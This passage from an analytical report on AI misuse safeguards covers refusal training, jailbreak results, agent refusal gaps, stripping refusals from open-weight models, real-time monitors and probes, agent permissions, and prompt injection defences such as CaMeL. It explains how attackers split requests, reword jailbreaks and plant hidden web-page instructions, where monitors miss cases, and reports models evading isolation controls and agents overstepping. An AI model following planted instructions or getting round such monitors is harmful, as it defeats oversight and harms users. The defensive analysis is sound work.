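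### Why refusal alone is not enough

The argument against relying on refusal has four premises: the text of a request often doesn't reveal intent; an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces; the attacker's words influence the same model that decides whether to refuse; and an attacker loses nothing from a refusal if they can try again. Each premise is true under some conditions and weaker under others.

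The premise about hidden intent holds best for dual-use work, such as the Mac password tool that both testers and thieves could use. But for the most dangerous material, a developer can have the model refuse everyone, since the few people with a legitimate need can apply for trusted access. Safe-completion reduces the problem further by focusing on what an answer would enable, though that doesn't help when legitimate and malicious users need the same exploit.

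Users can get around refusals by splitting a harmful project into pieces that the model sees separately. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Within a single conversation, a model can guard against this by considering earlier messages. OpenAI reports that Astra does better than its predecessors in difficult conversations about violence and self-harm, where typically no single message shows what the user intends. But a model can't see the earlier messages when the pieces arrive through different accounts.

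Splitting a harmful project into separate requests also takes skill. The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for, notice when one is wrong and fit them together. Someone who could do that for a biological weapon is not the novice in OpenAI's biology threat model. Splitting is therefore more worrying when used by skilled attackers, who want to save time, than by beginners, who need someone to explain the whole project.

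The jailbreak scores most directly support the point about influence. Sol answered 94.3% of severe biology prompts safely but refused only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks. The two sets aren't matched request for request, and the jailbreaks were chosen to be hard, so the difference overstates what an ordinary attacker could achieve. It still shows that a model that usually follows a rule can fail to apply it when someone has worked on the wording. The model has to assess the attacker's story using the same process that the story is designed to mislead.

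Astra scored 98.2% on the same jailbreaks, which shows that training can fix many of these weaknesses. Adding a separate monitor means the attacker must mislead a second system, but the monitor is still vulnerable because it too reads material that the attacker has shaped.

How much a refusal hinders an attacker depends on whether the provider records it and acts on it. If nobody records it, the attacker can keep rephrasing the request, and even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. If refused requests count towards a restriction or ban, each attempt puts the account at risk. OpenAI's biology threat model depends on attackers facing that risk. The risk matters less if a banned user can easily open another account, and it disappears if the attacker runs the model on his own computer.

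Together, the premises show that refusal is not enough on its own, but they don't show that it is useless. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly concludes that all current safeguard techniques are flawed but that layering them can offer much stronger protection.

When OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, most of the blocking came from system-level safeguards that OpenAI can loosen for vetted users. Daybreak Blue loosens these safeguards but keeps monitoring and some blocks in place. Astra completed 2.4% of the exploit tasks with the normal safeguards on and 92% under Blue. On OpenAI's set of advanced cyber requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even under Blue. OpenAI intends Blue to keep blocking work outside its scope, but the 3.5% figure doesn't separate the model's own refusals from the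 remaining blocks.

The system can also change what the model refuses for particular users. The stricter setting for higher-risk accounts makes Astra decline most of the dual-use cyber work it normally allows. Astra declines this work because the system has given it a fact about the user that the request didn't contain, not because it has become better at judging intent.

### Whether chat refusals carry over to agents

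Refusal training began with chat, where a model can do harm only by writing something harmful. An agent can also do harm through a tool call, without writing any harmful text. In 2024, two groups of researchers tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when acting as agents.

Andriushchenko and colleagues built AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks (440 with variations) in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agent works with simulated tools, so a threatening email it sends reaches nobody. The researchers recorded both refusals and how much of each task the agent completed, because a jailbreak is less dangerous if it leaves the agent unable to finish the task. They found that leading models complied with many of the malicious requests without any jailbreak.

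Kumar and colleagues gave 100 harmful tasks to agents that operate a web browser. Models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots often attempted them as browser agents. After people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one based on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

Both studies' results for particular models are now out of date. In a survey of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note further limits of AgentHarm: it covers only English, uses custom tools and leaves out attacks that unfold over several turns.

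*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found the same gap with a more direct comparison. For each of five models, the researchers matched 384 harmful requests across three settings: ordinary chat, an agent with tools, and an agent with tools under a more stressful framing. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. When given tools, each model made unsafe tool calls on a substantial share of the requests it had refused in chat. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions changed the size of the gap but didn't close it. The models included Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, which are far behind the current frontier.

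*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a second, less worrying comparison. Researchers ran eight models on AgentHarm requests, once in a single turn and once as agents working over many turns. The refusal rates differed by an average of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four models refused more often over many turns, and the other four refused less often.

The results may be compatible. *Behavior Beyond Text* examines the effect of adding tools, while the AgentHarm comparison examines the effect of a longer run. A model could become more likely to comply once it has tools, then change little over later steps. The measures also differ. The AgentHarm comparison counted a run as a refusal if it ended in one, even though an agent can make several harmful tool calls before declining. Mia and colleagues found a related problem in tests of two small models,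 where a safe final answer could hide unsafe planning or tool use.

Part of the gap may come from the way developers build agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in an agent setup that had no separate safety step and no way to refuse. Neither model refused any harmful task. When the agent had to think about safety before acting and could choose refusal as an action, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks. GPT-5 still completed 99% of the benign tasks, and GPT-4o completed 93%.

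The 0% deserves little weight because the agent had no option to refuse. The improvement is more informative because it suggests that these models could already recognise most of the harmful tasks, but that the software around them gave them no good way to refuse. Developers who build an agent on a hosted model can therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally.

For the newest models, the evidence comes mostly from the developer. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult agent conversations drawn from real use and grades its actions as well as its final reply. It reports that Astra recognises harmful requests and avoids harmful actions better than Sol, which fits with OpenAI now teaching refusal inside agent environments. But the clearest independent evidence of a gap comes from older open models, and measuring how much of it remains in Astra would require a similar matched comparison.

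### Open-weight models

A developer that hosts a model can surround weak refusals with stronger layers. An open-weight developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download them and run the model privately. GovAI divides current safeguards into those in the model, those in the deployment and those in governance. Monitoring and access control belong to the deployment, so of the layers described so far, a downloaded model retains only trained refusal.

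Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information but doesn't remove that information from its weights. According to O'Brien, who studies safeguards for open models, a bad actor can easily strip out the refusals with fine-tuning, a short course of further training on new examples. The attacker has no account that could be banned and can work for as long as he likes. He can also share the modified model, so other people don't have to repeat his work. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that modified text models without safeguards are already widespread.

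The developer also cannot repair a published model as it would a hosted one, because old copies keep working after it releases a safer version. This limitation is serious now that an open DeepSeek model performs almost as well as a restricted OpenAI model in simulated network attacks.

One response is tamper resistance, which means building safeguards that survive further training. Developers can try to make a finished model forget dangerous material, which is called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current unlearning methods are not always robust and can damage the model's other abilities. Anthropic sees the same difficulty and has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data before training, using a classifier to find the harmful documents.

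Researchers from Oxford, the open-source AI group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested how well filtering a model's training data resists tampering. They removed material related to biological threats, trained models from scratch on what remained, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best existing defences applied after training withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

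This means an attacker would have to teach the model a subject instead of removing a refusal. That takes data, computing time and enough expertise to collect the right material, all of which a novice lacks. A well-funded group could still do it. The experiment also used much smaller models than those at the frontier.

Filtering is less effective for agents that can search the web. The same researchers found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the model's context, and an agent with a browser can look up what its developer left out of its training data. Filtering then protects only against the use of information that is hard to find or hard to understand without prior knowledge.

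Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good general assistant. But writing exploits draws on the same understanding of software as fixing bugs, so a filter strict enough to remove a model's ability to write exploits would probably also damage its ability to fix bugs.

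## Monitors that read and block in real time

When a developer hosts a model, every answer passes through the developer's systems before it reaches the user. Monitors there can read answers that refusal training failed to prevent, and the user can't switch the monitors off.

### One conversation through GPT-5.6

Suppose the payroll thief persuades GPT-5.6 Sol that he is the company's security tester. He asks it to combine several flaws into a working exploit against the server, and Sol starts to help.

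OpenAI scans all conversations with fast topical classifiers. They check only whether a message concerns cybersecurity or the restricted areas of biology and chemistry, not whether it is harmful. The thief's request is about cybersecurity, so it goes on to a closer check, while a search for a plumber would get no further check. Sol and Terra have two kinds of topical classifier, one carried over from earlier models and one that uses the model's internal signals, and a flag from either triggers the closer check. Luna has only the older kind.

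The closer check is a reasoning monitor, a separate language model that OpenAI trained to compare content with its policy. The monitor assigns the answer to a category in OpenAI's threat taxonomy, if one applies, and blocks it if that category is high-risk. Exploit chains are in a high-risk category for anyone without trusted access, so the monitor blocks the thief's answer. If an administrator had pasted in a firewall log and asked what it meant, the topical classifier would have flagged that too, but the reasoning monitor should have released the answer.

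Sol sends its answer piece by piece, so part of an exploit could appear on an attacker's screen before a slow check finishes. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI therefore added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, which look for internal patterns suggesting that the model may be about to produce harmful content. When a classifier finds one, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, generation ends; otherwise the output resumes, and a legitimate user has experienced only a delay.

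Timing matters even more for an agent, because nobody can take back a command that has already run. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra a monitor that checks for overstepping while the agent keeps working, and warns that harmful actions can happen before this monitor intervenes.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes the same cybersecurity setup, a topical classifier followed by a reasoning monitor, but without activation classifiers. Astra keeps the full GPT-5.6 design.

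### Why the cheap check comes first

Running a reasoning monitor on every message would mean paying for a second language model to read millions of messages about everyday topics such as recipes and holiday plans. A cheaper topical classifier can run first and remove most of that traffic. This first stage should flag too much rather than too little, as in OpenAI's monitoring for overstepping models, because the reasoning monitor may never read the messages it misses.

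Sorting by topic also makes a classifier harder to fool with a cover story. The thief may make his request seem less harmful by posing as a security tester, but the request is still about cybersecurity, so he has to disguise the subject itself to get past a topical classifier.

OpenAI trains its biology monitors separately from the model so that they don't fail in the same cases. Separate training also lets a developer update a monitor to cover a new threat without retraining the much larger model. Activation classifiers are a partial exception because internal signals differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new set of classifiers for each one.

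### Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how much computing power its monitors use and how often they wrongly refuse requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described a system with one monitor for prompts and another for answers.

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts explaining how to purify certain chemicals. The researchers had a model without refusal training write both permitted and restricted requests and answers. They then translated and paraphrased these, added known and machine-generated jailbreaks, and mixed in harmless text from contractors. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

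The answer monitor produces a score at every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had correctly flagged the text.

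The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version. Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training with this version, compared with 14% without it. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, not on this version with its tolerable refusal rate. Participants in a later bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

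Separate monitors for prompts and answers could also miss harmful exchanges in which each part looks harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt. It used 50% more computing power than the pair.

A smaller model placed in front reduced the cost by passing only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The smaller model cost about a third as much to run but had to read everything, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the total. Any further large saving had to come from a cheaper first check. In the final version, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first check is a monitor that reads that model's internal signals at almost no cost.

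The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious breaches found in testing | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer monitors | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
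| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious breach, which took 30 hours. No tester got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The saving in computing power is large and fairly certain. If the older pair still increased the computation needed to run a model by 23.7%, the final version would increase it by less than 1%.

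The improvement in security is less certain because the breach counts are small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, and would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their updated copy of the older pair refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came before the new design, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two systems immediately before it.

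These results may not hold for the much more capable models Anthropic has since released. Anthropic's access test on Claude Opus 5.5 can't show whether they do, because it covered cybersecurity, whereas the classifier contests used questions about weapons of mass destruction and paid people to find jailbreaks.

### Reading the model's internal signals

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write next. Anthropic's monitor is a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation classifier. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

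z = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A standard function turns *z* into a probability of harm.

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

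Training a probe to stop an answer partway is harder than the formula suggests, because the training data labels each answer only as a whole. Two answers might open with the same advice on setting up laboratory equipment, after which one describes a school experiment and the other a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm during the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

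Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged *z* over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer. They also gave each position in the answer a weight in training, which grows exponentially with the averaged score:

weight at position *t* = exp(z̄ₜ) / sum of exp(z̄) over all positions

Training then gives almost no weight to positions where the probe finds no sign of harm, so the probe isn't penalised for treating the harmless opening as harmless. But it gives heavy weight to a confident alarm in a harmless answer, which suits a live monitor because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

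The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. For a fair comparison, they set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a much more expensive monitor built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block answers on its own.

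In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based monitor. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the monitor at 0.45. On the red-teaming exchanges, combining a probe with a text monitor worked better than combining two text monitors.

### Whether the checks miss the same cases

Cunningham and colleagues compared how different monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with a text monitor than two text monitors agreed with each other, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. How much protection an extra layer adds may therefore depend less on training the monitors separately than on giving them different evidence to work with.

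OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough test of the same question. The test set is deliberately hard and combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. OpenAI reports recall for prompts, the model's answers and overall. The last column shows what recall would be if a harmful case had two independent chances of being caught.

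| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

For cybersecurity, the prompt check misses 25.1% of cases and the answer check misses 20.2%. If the misses were independent, about 5.1% of cases (0.251 × 0.202) would get past both checks, and the two together would catch 94.9%.

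This calculation assumes that "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer. OpenAI calls the figures end-to-end performance but doesn't define the term further. The "overall" figure is higher than the other two in each area, so it can't be their average. Counting cases caught at either point would explain this and is the most likely meaning, though OpenAI may have scored prompts and answers on partly different examples.

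If the assumption is right, the checks overlap almost completely in cybersecurity, so the prompt check adds very little. The answer check missed 20.2% of cases, and the prompt check caught only 0.8 percentage points of that, or about one missed case in 25. In biology, the prompt check is clearly useful because it caught about half of what the answer check missed. The checks are far from independent in both fields.

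One plausible reason is that harmful cyber requests often look like routine administration, and the scripts written in response probably do too. In biology, by contrast, an innocent-sounding question may still produce an answer full of recognisable laboratory detail. The choice of test cases may also exaggerate the overlap, because borderline cases are hard to classify from either the prompt or the answer.

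These figures compare two readings by the same monitoring system, so they don't show how often the monitor misses the same requests as the model's trained refusal. Measuring that overlap would require counting the harmful requests that got past refusal and how many of those the monitor caught. OpenAI hasn't published those counts.

The system card for GPT-5.5 has some indirect evidence that the layers back each other up better in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology tests, persistent experts could get past the model's refusals, but OpenAI says the reasoning monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks they used. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that got through the safeguards as a whole. A few expert attacks can't establish a rate, but the recall figures suggest the same difference.

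OpenAI also tested its GPT-5.6 safeguards on six new biology tasks, which it developed to prepare for models that might reach the Critical level. In early results, recall on the red-teamers' key prompts was 93.5%, close to the 94.8% on the main test set.

### A million conversations

Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Suppose its monitor catches 80.6% of the harmful ones, the recall OpenAI reports for cybersecurity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, the rate Anthropic allowed when it compared its classifiers.

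The monitor catches 81 harmful conversations and misses 19. It also flags about 1,000 legitimate ones (0.1% of 999,900), so about one flag in 13 is correct. If every flag blocks the user, the service blocks about 12 legitimate users for each harmful one.

Adding a closer check that confirms 95% of the harmful flags and clears 95% of the legitimate ones cuts the number of legitimate users blocked from 1,000 to 50. But the system now catches only 77 harmful conversations, because the check wrongly clears a few and can't recover any that the monitor missed.

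The developer can catch those cases by making the initial monitor more sensitive. Say it now flags 98 of the 100 harmful conversations and 5% of the legitimate ones, or about 50,000. Most of the additional conversations are easy to clear, so suppose the closer check wrongly blocks 0.2% of the legitimate ones it receives.

| Arrangement | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
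| One monitor | 81 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Closer check added | 77 | 23 | 50 |
| Closer check and a more sensitive monitor | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The last arrangement beats the single monitor on both counts, but only if the closer check is very accurate on conversations that already look suspicious. If both stages tend to mistake the same security work for an attack, the closer check will clear far fewer false alarms.

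Anthropic's final system operates on a similar scale. During a month of observation on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, its probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the closer monitor, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 closer checks and 500 refusals, so the closer monitor cleared over 99% of what it received. Even if 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flagged exchanges were actually harmful.

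Legitimate users are more likely to run into a false alarm when they use agents, because a long job gives the monitor many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a monitor has a 0.05% chance of wrongly stopping any one exchange, and a long programming job takes an agent 200 exchanges. If the false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%. In practice they probably cluster, so that some users run into them repeatedly and most never do. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, as well as long-running agent tasks.

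### What happens to a blocked user

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The increase is hard to explain by better detection alone, because the earlier safeguards would have had to miss at least 90% of such activity. Yet OpenAI also says that Sol's reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

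Some of the increase may have come from the activation classifiers, which could send more borderline material to the reasoning monitor, or from users attempting more restricted work with a more capable model. Some of it probably comes from legitimate work, since OpenAI describes its approach as deliberately conservative at launch and plans to reduce the effect on benign users later.

OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Someone who was only debugging a login page can still finish the task, perhaps with slightly worse help. An attacker can also retry, but the weaker model is less useful for a serious attack, and if it is another GPT-5.6 model, the topical classifiers and the reasoning monitor still apply. Because the retry option makes false alarms less disruptive, OpenAI can keep its strongest model's monitors more sensitive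 than users might otherwise tolerate.

Switching to a weaker model is least useful to defenders whose work needs the strongest one, so they need trusted access. A security team trying to confirm a subtle flaw may find that the weaker model can't follow the code, and a long agent task may fail if a weaker model takes over halfway through.

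## Limits on what the agent can reach and do

Unlike refusals and monitors, limits on an agent's actions don't depend on working out what a request means. If the plumber agent pays with a card that has a £200 limit, a £5,000 payment fails, whether the agent misread the quote, followed a stranger's instructions or had a good reason to pay.

Ng, Han and colleagues argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) that safety belongs in the software around the model. A sandbox limits what an agent can do however the model was trained. Engineers can usually detect violations of a fixed rule, whereas they may not notice a flaw in training. But a fixed rule can't separate good uses of a permitted action from bad ones. As Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an agent allowed to send email can put confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

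### Five limits and who sets them

Permissions determine which tools, files and accounts an agent can use. The company that deploys the agent usually sets them, and it is safest to grant only what the job needs. An agent that writes code, for example, shouldn't be able to release it to customers. Tight permissions make it harder for a dishonest employee to use the company's agent to open payroll files he can't open himself. They also reduce what a stranger gains by hijacking the agent.

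Users often loosen permissions for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

Network restrictions limit which addresses the agent can contact, so they can stop it from attacking outside systems or sending stolen files to them. An isolated environment runs the agent's commands on a separate machine, so a destructive command can damage little outside that machine. Whoever runs the environment controls both protections. That is the developer if the agent works in the developer's cloud, the deploying company if it works on company servers, and the user if it works on the user's laptop.

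Isolation takes upkeep and can fail. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models in the attack on Hugging Face got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

Spending and rate limits matter most against attacks on many targets. An attacker might try 10,000 weakly protected devices in the hope of getting into 50. If the service let each account work on only 200 devices a day, the attack would take 50 days instead of one night, and the developer would have time to notice it. The same limit would barely slow someone who wanted a single payroll server. Developers set limits on their own services, and a deploying company or user can add a budget.

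The last limit is confirmation, where the agent stops before a consequential step, such as a payment, and asks the user to approve it.

| Limit | Misuse it hinders | Who usually sets it | If a malicious user runs the agent himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Use of accounts and files that the job doesn't need | Deploying company or user | He grants everything he has |
| Network restrictions | Attacks on outside systems, removal of stolen data | Whoever runs the environment | He removes them |
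| Isolated environment | Damage to other files and systems | Whoever runs the environment | He works outside it |
| Spending and rate limits | Mass attacks, unwanted purchases | Developer, deploying company or user | Only the developer's limits remain |
| Confirmation | Payments and messages the user didn't want | Developer and deploying company | He approves every step |

### When the attacker owns the machine

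Most of these limits protect the user and the operator from the agent but offer little protection from the user. If the payroll thief installs a programming agent on his own laptop, its commands run there, and he decides what they can reach. He needs no skill to remove the safeguards, because an ordinary setting turns them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, presumably mostly by honest people in a hurry.

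Claude Code's auto mode has the same limitation. It replaces most approval requests with an automated check that blocks destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. The check also asks whether the user authorised the action, which is a sensible way to catch an agent that oversteps but doesn't stop the thief, because he authorised the break-in. The check is meant to block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even when the user asks for them, but Anthropic notes that the user can still leave auto mode or run the command himself.

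Only the safeguards on the developer's servers remain in place. The hosted model has to write each command before the laptop can run it, so the model can still refuse, and OpenAI's real-time monitors can still block the answer. The developer's rate limits and account-level enforcement still apply. If the developer also hosts the agent's working environment, that environment's isolation and network restrictions remain too.

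### Prompt injection

Suppose an honest user asks the plumber agent for the best-reviewed firm in town. One firm has hidden an instruction on its web page for visiting agents to recommend it above all others. The agent has to read the page to do its job, so the instruction ends up in the same stream of text as the user's request. Language models have no built-in barrier between instructions and other text, so the agent may follow the hidden instruction and recommend a worse plumber.

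The same weakness is serious when the agent can open the user's email or move money. The stranger doesn't need an account with the developer, because he is using the user's account, with its verified identity, clean record and saved logins. Vetting doesn't help, because the person who passed the checks isn't the one giving the instructions. Monitors may also miss the attack, because an action such as forwarding a document to a new address contains no exploit code and looks like office work.

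OpenAI tests how well its models resist instructions planted in the material that tools return. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. It scored 0.910 on stronger attacks through search and function calling (the use of tools that other developers define). If that score is the share of attacks that failed, about nine in 100 worked. GPT-5.4 scored much lower, at 0.697, while the smaller Terra scored higher, at 0.946.

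OpenAI describes these as known attacks, so the scores, like those on its fixed set of jailbreaks, can't show how the model would handle an attacker who keeps adapting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 949 attacks in its benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5. It doesn't take this as evidence of general robustness, because larger tests with attackers who adapt have found successful attacks on every frontier model they covered.

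Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, a planted message read by 100,000 agents could hijack 400 of them. This estimate assumes the attacker has no better attacks than those tested.

Sol did much worse against a different set of attacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. When Sol had full access to the machine, 137 of the 720 attacks succeeded, or 19.03%. With the automatic review in Codex, 42 succeeded, or 5.83%. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

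Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, commissioned the test and published the results. The evaluators also used their own browser connection, so the test left out protections in OpenAI's browser product, and OpenAI has since updated the review feature. These are good reasons not to use the results to rank the companies, but the results still show that a model with a perfect score on one set of injections can do badly on another.

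### Asking the user first

If an injection gets through, a confirmation request may be the user's last chance to stop it. OpenAI trains its models to follow a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and any confirmation policy from the company building on the model. In tests of agents operating a computer, Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The general score has hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which scored 0.94.

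OpenAI doesn't define these scores. They presumably measure how often the model handles confirmation as the policy requires, but they don't measure whether users read the confirmation requests.

People often approve dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weak evidence by itself because most requests are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

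Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own systems may be more careful. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, because they were just as low at the start.

Planted text that hijacks the agent can't directly influence the automated check, as it might a tired person. Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the web pages the agent has read and the agent's own explanations. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the check missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

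Asking for approval less often may help people pay attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could read public data after a basic check, would sometimes need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files, and would need stronger proof of approval for irreversible steps such as bank transfers.

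### Separating instructions from data

Permissions and confirmations limit the damage once a model has accepted planted instructions. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps those instructions away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. CaMeL handles the job in four steps:

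1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the channel's messages, which the planning model never receives.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The software labels the address with where it came from and who may read it, checks those labels against its security rules, and sends the message if the rules allow it.

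Suppose someone has posted a line in the channel telling agents to forward the user's calendar. The line may mislead the second model, but that model can only return a value for the address, and the program has no step that forwards a calendar. CaMeL's central security claim is that outside text can't add an action to the plan. This guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it holds however the attack is worded.

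The claim doesn't cover the contents of each step. A planted message could still make the second model return the wrong address, which the labels are meant to catch. But a rule against using addresses from untrusted sources would also block the legitimate message, because Bob's real address came from the same channel.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67% of the benchmark's tasks, and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

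Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial tasks with and without CaMeL. CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off the rules on data, so this drop came from having to plan ahead. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output is available. Adding the rules back would probably lower the completion rate further.

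They also found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. One agent correctly treats a planted sentence as data, but a coordinating agent then includes it in a request to a third agent, which treats the whole request as instructions from its user. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The repair reduced the share of tasks completed on the industrial benchmark by another 3.2 points.

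Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. Against Claude Fable 5, one of the two strongest models, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and none succeeded with it. Against GPT-5.5, the other, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. The measured benefit for newer models is therefore small, though it could be larger against attackers who adapt.

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because they normally check the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Attackers could still use a fake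 button to steer the agent down a branch that the planner had written for something else.

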